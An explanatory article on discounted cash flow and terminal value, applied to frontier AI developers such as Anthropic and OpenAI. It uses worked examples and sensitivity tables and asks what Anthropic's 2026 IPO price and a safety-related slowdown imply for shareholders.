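# Terminal Value in the Valuation of Frontier AI Developers and the Price of Delay for Safety

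## How a company is valued from its future cash flows

Discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation estimates what a company is worth from the cash it will produce for its investors. An analyst forecasts that cash year by year for a limited time, often ten years, and estimates a single figure, the terminal value, for everything that comes afterwards. The analyst then reduces each amount to account for the wait and the risk. The terminal value usually makes up most of the total for a company that spends heavily now and expects to earn its money later.

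Anthropic and OpenAI fit that description. Both are frontier AI developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models, and the heads of both have said that AI development should go more slowly for the sake of safety. Even if most of a developer's value lies more than ten years ahead, a delay of some months could be expensive for its shareholders. A few months are a small part of decades of cash flow, but falling behind rivals in that time could leave the company in a weaker position and reduce its later earnings. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced the shares for its stock market listing at a level that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so each 1% of its value is $15 billion.

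### Cash flow and present value

Free cash flow is the cash left for investors after a company has paid its operating costs, taxes and investment. It can differ enormously from the profit or loss in the accounts. Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72 billion of that was a non-cash charge for the conversion option in its convertible bonds (bonds that holders can exchange for shares). Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, excludes this charge and calculates an operating loss of a little over $8 billion. To get free cash flow, investment must also be subtracted.

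Each cash flow in a valuation is a forecast, and it should be the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an even chance of $200 or nothing counts as $100.

Money that arrives later is worth less today, because an investor could put today's money to work in the meantime. The discount rate, written r, is the yearly return that investors require for holding an asset of a given risk. Dividing a future amount by (1 + r) once for every year of waiting gives its present value. At a discount rate of 10%:

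- $100 due in one year is worth 100 / 1.10 = $90.91 today.
- $100 due in ten years is worth 100 / 1.10^10 = $38.55 today.

To put the second line the other way round, $38.55 invested at 10% a year grows to $100 in ten years.

The discount rate is the riskless rate, roughly what a safe government bond pays, plus a premium for risk. Analysts commonly scale the premium for shares by beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the whole market, where 1 is average. The textbook chapter *Closure in Valuation* gives betas above 1.5, or even 2, for some fast-growing firms, and recommends no more than about 1.2 once a firm has matured. Careful analysts therefore lower r over time when they model a young company. The formulas below use one rate for simplicity.

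### The forecast period and the terminal value

A company has no fixed end date, and nobody can forecast its cash flows one by one forever. So the analyst stops at some year N. The years up to N are the forecast period, and the terminal value (TV) stands for all the cash flows after it, valued as of the end of year N. The value of the company today is then

V = Σ FCF_t / (1 + r)^t + TV / (1 + r)^N

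where FCF_t is the free cash flow in year t and the sum runs from t = 1 to t = N. The terminal value needs discounting like everything else, since it is a value N years from now.

The forecast period should be long enough for the company's growth to settle at a rate it could sustain indefinitely. *Closure in Valuation* bases the length on the firm's size relative to its market, its current growth and returns, and above all how well it can keep competitors out. In three examples from around 2000, it assigns no years of high growth to Consolidated Edison, a regulated electricity monopoly in New York, and five to Procter & Gamble because of its strong brands. It assigns ten to Amgen, a biotechnology firm, because patents and slow drug approval hold off rivals.

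By that standard, forecasting ten years of high growth for an AI developer assumes a lot about its defences against competitors. Anthropic argues that businesses which build Claude, its family of models, into their operations will not want to remove it. Damodaran replies that this has not been fully tested yet, and notes that in the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI gained market share while some business customers moved to cheaper open-source models.

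### Setting the terminal value by constant growth

Analysts usually set the terminal value in one of two ways. (They can also estimate what the company's assets would fetch in a sale, but that suits a firm that will close down.) One way is to assume that after year N the free cash flow grows at a constant yearly rate forever. This is the long-run growth rate, written g, and the terminal value becomes

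TV = FCF_(N+1) / (r − g)

The formula is the sum of an infinite series. At the end of year N, the next year's cash flow is worth FCF_(N+1) / (1 + r). Each later cash flow is (1 + g) times as large as the one before it but arrives a year later, so its present value is (1 + g) / (1 + r) times as large. If g is below r, the terms shrink and the series adds up to the expression above. If g equals or exceeds r, the terms never shrink, the sum has no limit and the formula is meaningless.

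Suppose a company's free cash flow in year 11 is $100, the discount rate r is 10%, and the long-run growth rate g is 3%. The terminal value at the end of year 10 is $100 / (0.10 − 0.03), or about $1,429. Discounted over ten years, that is worth about $551 today.

Economics sets a tighter limit on g than the algebra does. A company that grew faster than the economy forever would eventually be larger than the economy, so *Closure in Valuation* takes the economy's growth rate as the ceiling. This is the domestic rate for a company that sells in only one country and the global rate for a multinational. The growth rate and the discount rate must either both include inflation or both exclude it. In the chapter's example, Coca-Cola's long-run growth rate could be as high as 5.5% with inflation included, but only 3% with it excluded.

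The ceiling on growth also keeps g below r. According to the chapter, the riskless rate tends towards the economy's growth rate over the long term, and the discount rate on a risky company is higher than the riskless rate. Its rule of thumb is therefore that long-run growth should not exceed the riskless rate used in the same valuation.

The growth rate g can be below the ceiling. An economy's growth is an average across young firms that grow fast and mature ones that grow slowly, so a mature firm may well grow more slowly than the economy, or even shrink. If a firm's cash flow is $100 million and falls by 5% a year, the firm is still worth $95 million / 0.15, or $633 million, at a 10% discount rate. According to the chapter, such a rate of decline is reasonable for an industry in the position of typewriter makers after the personal computer arrived.

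### Setting it by a multiple

The other way to estimate terminal value is to multiply the company's expected earnings or revenue in year N by a chosen number, called a multiple. If expected revenue is $6 billion and the multiple is 2, the terminal value is $12 billion. *The Little Book of Valuation* describes a multiple of earnings as the most common method. It is also the quickest, and it doesn't use an explicit growth rate.

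There is one inside it all the same. Rearranging the constant-growth formula gives the rate that any terminal value implies:

g = r − FCF_(N+1) / TV

If the company with $6 billion of revenue has free cash flow of $0.6 billion in the following year and a discount rate of 10%, a terminal value of $12 billion implies growth of 5% a year forever. Raising the revenue multiple from 2 to 3 increases the implied rate to 6.7%, which would exceed the chapter's limit for Coca-Cola. An analyst who would never use 6.7% as a perpetual growth rate can end up assuming it by choosing a multiple that looks unremarkable.

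Where the multiple comes from matters too. Analysts mostly take it from the prices at which similar companies trade now, and then the result is no longer an independent estimate of value. Damodaran, in *Session 9*, of his valuation lectures, makes the point that this turns the exercise into a relative valuation, one that says what a company is worth if the market has priced its peers correctly. Elsewhere in his teaching notes Damodaran calls such models "Trojan Horse DCFs", because a market price has got in under the cover of a cash flow forecast. (A multiple worked out from the model's own growth, risk and cash flow assumptions escapes the charge, but it is then the constant-growth formula in another form.)

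In October 2026 Damodaran argued that investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI rather than value them when the companies went public, using measures such as the annualised run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A model that takes its multiple from such prices builds investors' current mood into its estimate of what the company will be worth in ten years.

### Whether the method suits an AI developer

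Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, doubts that this method tells an investor much about a company like Anthropic, because "the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics" and nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in five years. He suspects that the gap between valuations of $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion comes down to whether the analyst assumed perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. That is too strong if taken literally, since at a discount rate of 10% the extra half point raises the terminal value by only about 8%, and most of a 50% gap must come from other assumptions. But his broader point holds, because a valuation based on a bad forecast is unreliable even when the arithmetic is correct.

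Economics Online's *Real Options Theory* objects to the single discount rate because research at a frontier developer either yields a new capability or does not. Averaging over outcomes partly addresses this objection, but a simple average omits the value of the company's freedom to change course as it learns, by investing more if a product succeeds and stopping if it fails. A DCF model includes that value only if the analyst builds in those later choices.

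These objections matter more for estimating Anthropic's value than for estimating the cost of a delay. The cost of a delay is the difference between the same model's valuations with and without it. If the analyst mistakenly doubles every cash flow, both valuations double and the percentage lost is unchanged. Errors in r and g do not cancel this way, and neither do errors in estimating how the delay affects the company's position among its rivals, which is by far the hardest of these inputs to estimate.

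### What counts as a safety-related delay

A safety-related delay is the postponement or slowing of a training run, release or roll-out in order to reduce risk, whether a developer chooses it or a government or an agreement imposes it. A developer that releases a model late because it is short of chips loses revenue in the same way without gaining any safety, and the delay does not count because its purpose was not to reduce risk. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026 while it continues its safety work. That decision also falls outside the definition, because it postpones a sale of shares and does not change the timetable for the models.

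Some delays affect deployment, when customers first get to use a finished model. A developer may test the model for several more weeks before release. It may at first restrict access to a small group of trusted customers, so part of the revenue still arrives on time. Or it may hold the model back altogether until it has better safeguards. In each case the company has already paid for the training, and its researchers can usually keep using the model and start work on the next one.

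If a developer delays development by pausing a training run, neither customers nor the company's own staff can use the model yet, and whatever the company meant to build on it has to wait as well. A pause may not save much money either. According to Damodaran, Anthropic has disclosed commitments to buy computing power worth hundreds of billions of dollars in future years, and a developer with contracts of that sort would presumably still have to pay during a pause. But he also reports that a shortage of computing capacity held back Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026. In such conditions, chips freed from training could earn money by serving customers.

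Developers can also agree to limit the pace of progress. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, quickly agreed (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, summed up the four biggest developers' new position as safety ahead of growth, "even at a cost". Any of them could in theory slow down alone at any time, as Huamani and Chan observe, but competition discourages this, so the proposals rely on the companies acting together and to some extent on government regulation. The same six-month delay can affect shareholders very differently depending on whether it is unilateral (made by one developer alone) or coordinated (shared by its main rivals), since only a unilateral delay gives competitors time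 to pull ahead.

A deployment delay first lowers the free cash flows of the next year or two, while a development delay affects later cash flows, from products the company has yet to build. With the forecast period fixed, either delay changes the terminal value only if it changes FCF_(N+1), r or g.

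## Why the terminal value dominates and how growth assumptions move it

A worked example helps show how much each of those three inputs matters. The developer in it is invented, and its figures do not describe Anthropic, OpenAI or any other real firm. It spends more cash than it takes in for two years, breaks even in the third, and then produces a surplus that grows quickly at first and more slowly towards the end. The table gives its free cash flow in billions of dollars and what each year's cash is worth today at a 10% discount rate.

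| Year | Free cash flow | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −40 | −36.4 |
| 2 | −30 | −24.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 27.3 |
| 5 | 80 | 49.7 |
| 6 | 120 | 67.7 |
| 7 | 150 | 77.0 |
| 8 | 175 | 81.6 |
| 9 | 195 | 82.7 |
| 10 | 210 | 81.0 |

The 10% rate matches the cost of capital for Anthropic in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), a set of slides on AI as a business. The long-run growth rate g is 4%, which is about what 2% real growth and 2% inflation add up to. The valuation then takes four steps:

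1. The present values of the ten forecast years add up to $406 billion.
2. Free cash flow in year 11 is 210 × 1.04 = $218.4 billion.
3. The terminal value at the end of year 10 is 218.4 / (0.10 − 0.04) = $3,640 billion.
4. Discounted over ten years, that is 3,640 / 1.10^10 = $1,403 billion today.

The ten years the analyst forecast individually contribute $406 billion to the company's value, and the terminal value contributes $1,403 billion, for a total of $1,809 billion. The terminal share, the fraction of the total that comes from the terminal value, is 1,403 / 1,809, or 78%.

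Most of that 78% would also be present for a company whose cash flow already grows at the steady rate g. After N years, such a company's value is (1 + g)^N times as large, and discounting divides it by (1 + r)^N, so its terminal share is ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^N. With the example developer's rates and a ten-year forecast, this share is 57%. The remaining 21 percentage points come from the timing of the developer's cash flows, with losses early and large surpluses late.

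With a five-year forecast, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 2%, the same formula gives a terminal share of 75%. That is also the lowest share in a table of invented growth companies in *Myth 5.5 terminal value ate my DCF* (Damodaran, 2016). Damodaran argues that analysts should worry when the terminal value does *not* make up the bulk of a DCF valuation. He points out that shareholders have always earned most of their return from rising prices. On US shares between 1928 and 2015, price appreciation supplied about 70% of the return over ten-year holding periods, and dividends supplied the rest. This is a good reason not to treat a high terminal share as a spreadsheet error, but it is no reason to trust an analyst's particular estimate of terminal value.

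### How steeply value rises with growth

If g is 3% instead of 4%, the example developer is worth $1,597 billion, or 12% less. If g is 5%, it is worth $2,106 billion, or 16% more.

The formula for the terminal value, FCF_(N+1) / (r − g), accounts for both the size of these jumps and the difference between them. Suppose g rises slightly while the cash flow in year N + 1 stays the same. The denominator shrinks, and the proportional rise in the terminal value is the change in g divided by (r − g). Written as a derivative,

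(1 / TV) × dTV/dg = 1 / (r − g)

With r at 10% and g at 4%, the gap is 0.06 and the sensitivity is 1 / 0.06, or 16.7. Each extra percentage point of growth adds roughly 16.7% to the terminal value, plus about another 1% because the year 11 cash flow is slightly larger. This estimate is exact only for tiny changes, because the gap narrows as g rises. Raising g from 4% to 5% adds 21%, while lowering it to 3% removes 15%. At a growth rate of 8%, the gap is two points, the sensitivity is 50, and one more point of growth doubles the terminal value. *The Little Book of Valuation* compares the formula to a piggy bank that analysts open whenever a valuation is lower than they would like.

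The discount rate has an even larger effect. A higher r lowers the terminal value for the same reason that a higher g raises it, and it also discounts that value more heavily over the ten years before the terminal date. The next table gives the example developer's value in billions of dollars, with the terminal share in brackets.

| | g = 3% | g = 4% | g = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 9% | 1,961 (78%) | 2,283 (81%) | 2,767 (84%) |
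| r = 10% | 1,597 (75%) | 1,809 (78%) | 2,106 (81%) |
| r = 11% | 1,328 (72%) | 1,475 (75%) | 1,670 (77%) |

Lowering the discount rate by one point and raising the terminal growth rate by one point increases the value from $1,809 billion to $2,767 billion, even though cash flows in the first ten years stay the same. Raising both rates by one point keeps the gap between them at six points and reduces the value from $1,809 billion to $1,670 billion, a loss of 8%.

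The terminal value depends on the forecast years as well as on r and g, because it starts from the cash flow that the forecast period ends with. Damodaran therefore calls it a dangerous leap to conclude that an analyst should spend all the available effort on r and g and hurry through the forecast. He tests this on a firm with $100 million of after-tax operating income, five years of fast growth, and 2% growth from then on. When the firm's return on equity equals its cost of equity, adding ten percentage points to growth in those five years raises the terminal value from $1,380 million to $2,006 million, even though long-run growth stays at 2%.

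The same is true of the example developer. If its year 10 cash flow were $200 billion instead of $210 billion, the shortfall in that year would reduce the developer's present value by about $4 billion. The lower base for the terminal value would reduce it by another $67 billion.

### Terminal shares above 100%

The terminal share is the discounted terminal value divided by the present value of the whole company. If the discounted cash flows from the forecast years add up to less than zero, the company is worth less than its discounted terminal value, and the share exceeds 100%.

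Suppose the example developer has to spend an extra $150 billion in each of its first four years to reach the same position. The forecast years are then worth −$70 billion and the company is worth $1,334 billion, so the terminal value is 105% of the total. In Damodaran's table, this share reaches 170% for a firm that grows ten percentage points faster than normal for five years while earning two percentage points less than its cost of equity.

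The terminal value can account for more than 100% of a company's estimated value because the early cash flows are negative. If the company sells new shares to cover those losses, its existing shareholders will own only part of the company by the time the terminal value arrives, and the negative cash flows in the model represent the part they have given up. They do not have to hold their shares until year 10 to get their money back, since the share price should rise as the company approaches its profitable years.

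The extra spending in this example raises the terminal share from 78% to 105% but lowers the company's value by $475 billion, so a rising terminal share does not by itself mean a company is worth more.

### Can a company outgrow the economy?

Analysts usually cap g at the growth rate of the economy. Damodaran, in his slides *Terminal Value*, calls this cap "not a debatable assumption, since it is mathematical". Cornell and Gerger (2022), in *Long-run Growth Rates in Discounted Cash Flow Models*, also treat the cap as mathematical and add that practitioners do not always apply it.

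The riskless rate, Damodaran's stand-in for the economy's growth, has on average been a slightly stricter limit than growth itself. Between 1954 and 2015, the yield on ten-year US government bonds averaged 5.93% and nominal economic growth averaged 6.67%. He also uses the riskless rate because a fixed limit keeps him from adjusting g until the valuation gives the result he hoped for.

The mathematical argument is correct, but it rules out very little of the terminal value. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put US output in 2026 at about $31.5 trillion. If output grows at 4% a year and the example developer's cash flow grows at 7% after year 10, the cash flow will overtake the US economy about 190 years later, which is impossible. But at a 10% discount rate, all the cash flow after that date makes up only 0.5% of the terminal value. Without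 it, the terminal value would still be more than twice as large as the one with g at 4%.

So the case against a g of 7% has to rest mostly on economics. The developer would have to grow much faster than the economy for many decades, without a rival, regulator or cheaper technology ending that growth. If an analyst expects another ten years of such growth, those years belong in the forecast period, where readers can see them and disagree.

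### Growth has to be paid for

The sensitivity of 1 / (r − g) assumes that extra growth is free. Usually it isn't. A company grows by reinvesting part of its profit, and its growth rate is the share of profit it reinvests multiplied by the return on that new investment. Call the return R. To grow at g the company must reinvest the fraction g / R, and the terminal value becomes

TV = profit_(N+1) × (1 − g / R) / (r − g)

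where profit means operating profit after tax. A higher g now shrinks the denominator and the cash flow at the same time. The sensitivity to growth is

1 / (r − g) − 1 / (R − g)

If R equals r, the two terms cancel and growth adds no value. If R is below r, the result is negative, and the company would be worth more if it grew less.

The next table shows the effect of raising the example developer's g from 4% to 5% under four assumptions about R. In each row, the year 11 profit is whatever amount leaves a free cash flow of $218.4 billion when g is 4%, so the terminal value always starts at $3,640 billion. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

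| Return on new investment (R) | Profit in year 11 | Free cash flow if g = 5% | Terminal value if g = 5% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth needs no investment | 218.4 | 218.4 | 4,368 | +20% |
| 20% | 273.0 | 204.8 | 4,095 | +12.5% |
| 10% | 364.0 | 182.0 | 3,640 | 0% |
| 8% | 436.8 | 163.8 | 3,276 | −10% |

Damodaran estimates that about half of all DCF valuations make the assumption in the top row. They set capital spending equal to depreciation once growth is stable but let profits keep growing, which implies that the return on capital eventually becomes infinite. Some purists go to the other extreme and insist on R = r for every mature company, because no competitive advantage lasts forever. Damodaran sees their point but argues that unusually high returns tend to last far longer than unusually fast growth.

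It is hard to say where an AI developer belongs in this table. In a June 2026 interview, published as Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, Damodaran warned that growth with huge reinvestment and thin gross margins can add no value or even destroy it. Serving a powerful model requires data centres, power and water, which make up most of its cost, and he doubts that this cost will fall much with scale, as it does for ordinary software. When he valued SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, he allowed for a bigger market in AI for businesses after reading the company's prospectus, but the lower margins there roughly cancelled the gain.

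If that pattern lasts, R will be close to r and the choice of g will hardly matter. The example developer's value would then depend on how much profit it makes by year 10. If a few developers keep strong pricing power, R will stay well above r, and small changes in g will change the example developer's estimated value by hundreds of billions of dollars.

### If AI makes the whole economy grow faster

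The cap on g assumes that the economy's growth rate is roughly known. That assumption is awkward for a frontier AI developer because its product might change that rate.

History is a reason for caution about growth assumptions. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), an account of a journal article by the economist Charles Jones, notes that US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer all arrived in that time without permanently changing the trend. Jones explains this by "weak links", meaning that production needs many different tasks and the slowest one limits total output however fast the others become. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

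In Jones and Tonetti's model in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), output would rise by less than a fifth if machines performed a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity. In one simulation, automation continues at the pace of the whole private business sector since 1950, and growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In another, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

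The first simulation barely changes the example developer's value. Even if the extra half percentage point of growth arrived as early as year 11 and r stayed the same, the company would be worth only about 7% more. The constant-growth formula doesn't apply to the second simulation, because the growth rate there isn't constant.

Other work treats much faster growth as a serious possibility. Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), finds that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. In their calculation, the steady growth rate rises more than tenfold even if land stays scarce and earns 5% of all income. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of research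 in other fields. Growth in that simulation becomes explosive within six years.

These studies disagree mainly about how soon the last human bottlenecks will disappear, and past data cannot settle that. Wachter and Wachter instead try to infer expected growth from companies' spending. Five large technology firms invested $381 billion in 2025 and planned about $755 billion for 2026. That investment will earn at least its cost only if AI becomes much more productive. The model they fit to the spending has expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk around it. This estimate relies on the companies' judgement and is too high if they are overbuilding.

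Faster growth would not necessarily raise share prices, because it would also raise the discount rate, r. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so interest rates have to rise to persuade them to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish conclude in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* that the net effect on share prices is unclear, since future profits and the rate that discounts them both go up. In Wachter and Wachter's model, most of the increase in r comes from the premium that investors demand for the risk of holding shares, which rises by about three percentage points, while the riskless rate rises by about half a point.

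Suppose the example developer's shares carry average market risk, so that those figures raise r from 10% to 13.5%. Suppose also that its cash flow after year 10 keeps pace with an economy growing at 7% plus 2% inflation, so that g rises from 4% to 9%. With cash flows in the first ten years unchanged, the company is worth $1,745 billion, slightly less than before despite the faster growth. If the company does not share in the economic boom and g stays at 4%, the higher r reduces its value to $959 billion, 47% less than before.

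The first ten years would probably change too in such a boom, so neither figure is a forecast. But the calculation shows the danger of changing one rate alone. Damodaran (2016) gives a more ordinary example of the same error. He takes a company worth $3.4 billion and lowers the riskless rate to 1.5% but changes no other input, including long-run growth. The value rises to $9.1 billion, and the terminal value makes up a larger share of it.

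Interest rates might not rise with growth. A July 2026 newsletter from Blockworks describes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI that replaces most human labour lifts growth from 2% to 11% while the riskless rate falls to nearly zero. Capping g at the economy's growth rate would then allow a g of 11%, while capping it at the riskless rate, Damodaran's stand-in for that growth rate, would allow almost no growth.

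### Whether dominance depends on where the forecast stops

An obvious objection to the 78% figure is that it depends on where the analyst stops listing yearly cash flows. The example developer's business does not change at the end of year 10. Damodaran (2016), in *Myth 5.1 if you don't believe in forever*, calls the terminal value by far the largest single cash flow in any DCF valuation, but it is a single cash flow only because the analyst has added up all the later years and entered them as one number.

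The objection is right about the terminal value's share. The next table shows valuations of the same company that differ only in the year the forecast stops. All use the same cash flows, with 4% growth after year 10. Amounts are present values in billions of dollars.

| Last forecast year | Forecast years | Terminal value | Total | Terminal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −34 | 1,843 | 1,809 | 102% |
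| 5 | 16 | 1,793 | 1,809 | 99% |
| 10 | 406 | 1,403 | 1,809 | 78% |
| 20 | 1,008 | 801 | 1,809 | 44% |
| 30 | 1,352 | 457 | 1,809 | 25% |
| 50 | 1,660 | 149 | 1,809 | 8% |

The total stays at $1,809 billion because every row contains the same cash. A longer forecast only moves some of it from one column to the other. An analyst can therefore produce almost any terminal share by choosing the forecast length, so the terminal shares of two valuations are comparable only if their forecasts are equally long.

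The choice of stopping year does not, however, change when the company receives its cash. Half of the example developer's value comes from cash that arrives after about year 18. An investor who pays $1,809 billion relies on those later years to the same extent whether the forecast covers ten years or fifty.

A longer forecast can also make a valuation look more robust than it is. With a ten-year forecast, raising g from 4% to 5% adds 16% to the company's value. With a twenty-year forecast, the same change adds only 9%, because it applies only from year 21. The analyst knows no more about years 11 to 20 than before, but growth in those years is now fixed at 4%, so varying g no longer tests it.

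Extra forecast years are useful when the analyst expects growth in them to differ from the terminal rate. The example developer's cash flow is still growing by 7.7% in year 10, and the base valuation assumes that growth falls to 4% the next year. If growth instead continued at 7% through year 20 and then fell to 4%, the company would be worth $2,168 billion, 20% more than in the base valuation, and the long-run growth rate would still be within the cap.

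## What the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI assume

At $1,809 billion, the example developer is worth roughly what investors have recently paid for Anthropic, though Anthropic's price has changed a lot. Fortune (2026) reported a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, after the company raised $30 billion. In May it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI in both value and reported revenue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). By August, six of its backers had told the Financial Times they expected a listing at $2 trillion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, calculates that this was 43 times Anthropic's last disclosed annualised revenue.

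The November offer price of $83 a share, or about $1.5 trillion for the company, was well below those hopes. The offering consisted of 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026). Together with a private placement, it raised about $119.5 billion before expenses (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

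A week later the shares were below the offer price. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 in the last full week of November and a close of $106.45 on the 30th. On 4 December the shares reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m. New York time, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌*, a Chinese news flash. At $114.44 and with about 18 billion shares, Anthropic is worth roughly $2.06 trillion, so 1% of the company is worth about $21 billion.

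The valuation rose 68% from the November low to the December record, in less than two weeks. To raise the example developer's value by as much, an analyst would have to increase g from 4% to 6.7%, with everything else unchanged. The calculations below use the offer price of $1.5 trillion, which is fixed.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

On 2 November, Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and the research firm Sacra report the main figures. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

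| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating expenses | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating profit or loss | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |
| Computing and infrastructure, as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |

Revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier, but quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Anthropic blames the operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which cost $5 billion in the quarter and is much more expensive than capacity under its long-term contracts. Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The adjusted margin excludes that charge and stock-based pay. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter.

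Of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss, $21.9 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which used no cash. Operations produced $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, before investment. Damodaran points out that Anthropic's accounts show hardly any investment in computing power so far. Most of that spending is still to come. The company has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its bond rating is BB+, one step below investment grade, and its five largest customers supply a quarter of its revenue.

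Wang's August report for Reuters, *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*, describes bankers and investors pricing Anthropic on its projected revenue for 2028. Anthropic would have to grow by about 15% a quarter from its third-quarter level to bring in $195 billion that year, which is a third of its latest growth rate. Its short-range forecasts have also been cautious. It projected at least $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit for the second quarter, and beat both. The 2028 forecast is therefore not outlandish, but it covers only the first two years of a valuation in which most of the money arrives after the tenth year.

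### Working backwards from $1.5 trillion

The constant-growth formula also works in reverse. An analyst can start from the price, choose r and g, and solve for the cash flow that would justify it. The simplest version assumes that the free cash flows of the first ten years cancel out, so that early spending and later surpluses have equal present values. The terminal value then has to supply the whole price V, and the free cash flow needed in year 10 is

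FCF_10 = V × (1 + r)^10 × (r − g) / (1 + g)

With r at 10% and g at 4%, this comes to 1,500 × 2.594 × 0.06 / 1.04, or $224 billion. The requirement is lower if the ten years follow the example developer's pattern, because those years then contribute some of the value. The table gives both versions, in billions of dollars, for the base rates and for a more cautious pair of rates.

| | First ten years cancel out | First ten years follow the example developer |
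|---|---|---|
| r = 10%, g = 4% | 224 | 174 |
| r = 11%, g = 3% | 331 | 237 |

Anthropic's cash lowers these amounts, because buyers of the shares also get a claim on it. Damodaran put the cash at $114 billion before the listing and expected the offering to add about $100 billion. Subtracting $200 billion from the price reduces every figure in the table by 13%.

Anthropic would need about one and a half to three times the free cash flow of Apple, which generated a little under $100 billion in its 2025 financial year. Inflation accounts for some of the difference. At 2% a year, $224 billion in 2036 would buy what $184 billion buys now. Anthropic's operating cash flow in 2026 is running at about $9 billion a year. Even if all of that counted as free cash flow, it would have to grow by 38% a year for ten years to reach $224 billion.

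An investor who wants 10% a year from Anthropic, and receives no dividends, needs its $1.5 trillion valuation to grow to $3.9 trillion in ten years. Microsoft is worth $3.8 trillion today, according to The Straits Times. So the offer price makes sense if Anthropic's value in 2036, averaged across the possible outcomes, is about what Microsoft is worth now. Any chance that Anthropic fails has to be offset by outcomes in which it is worth even more.

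The research firm New Constructs did a similar calculation for a price of $2 trillion and reached a much more negative conclusion. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reports the firm's findings that Anthropic would need twice Nvidia's profits by 2035 to justify that price, and that the company may be worth only $144 billion. A believer in Anthropic could accept the first finding, since it describes what the price requires. The second depends on New Constructs' own forecast.

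### OpenAI's later payoff

OpenAI has disclosed far less. It filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June 2026 (PitchBook, 2026) but has since postponed it, so there is no public prospectus. Its latest target for a private valuation is $1.25 trillion, which EconoTimes describes as reduced. According to a May investment memo by Galileo Research (2026), OpenAI does not expect positive free cash flow until after 2030. The same memo gives 2028 or 2029 as the date when Anthropic becomes profitable, but Anthropic reported an operating profit for the quarter in which the memo appeared, so such dates can be wrong by years.

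If the break-even date for OpenAI is right, a DCF valuation that stopped at the end of 2030 would have a terminal share above 100%, even if the losses before then were small. At a discount rate of 10% and long-run growth of 4%, a value of $1.25 trillion requires $187 billion of free cash flow in year 10 if cash flows over the first ten years sum to zero in present value. Each $100 billion of net spending over those ten years, in present value, adds only about $15 billion to the requirement, so estimates of how much OpenAI will burn before it breaks even matter fairly little.

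### What the published valuations assume

Damodaran published a full DCF valuation of Anthropic two days after the company filed its prospectus, and arrived at $1.48 trillion. 金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese report on it, lists the main inputs:

- Revenue approaches $1 trillion in 2036. His best case is $1.5 trillion and his worst $200 billion.
- The operating margin is 27.5%.
- Every $3 of extra revenue takes $1 of investment.
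- The cost of capital is 9.74%.

If Anthropic met its own forecast for 2028, it would then have to grow by about 23% a year for eight years to reach $1 trillion.

The list does not include a long-run growth rate or a terminal share, but it allows a rough estimate. Operating profit in 2036 would be $275 billion, or about $206 billion after tax at an assumed 25%. If profit grew 3% a year from then on, it would be $212 billion the following year, of which $10 billion would go into new investment. The terminal value would be 202 / (0.0974 − 0.03), or about $3,000 billion. Discounted over ten years, that is $1,186 billion, or 80% of Damodaran's total.

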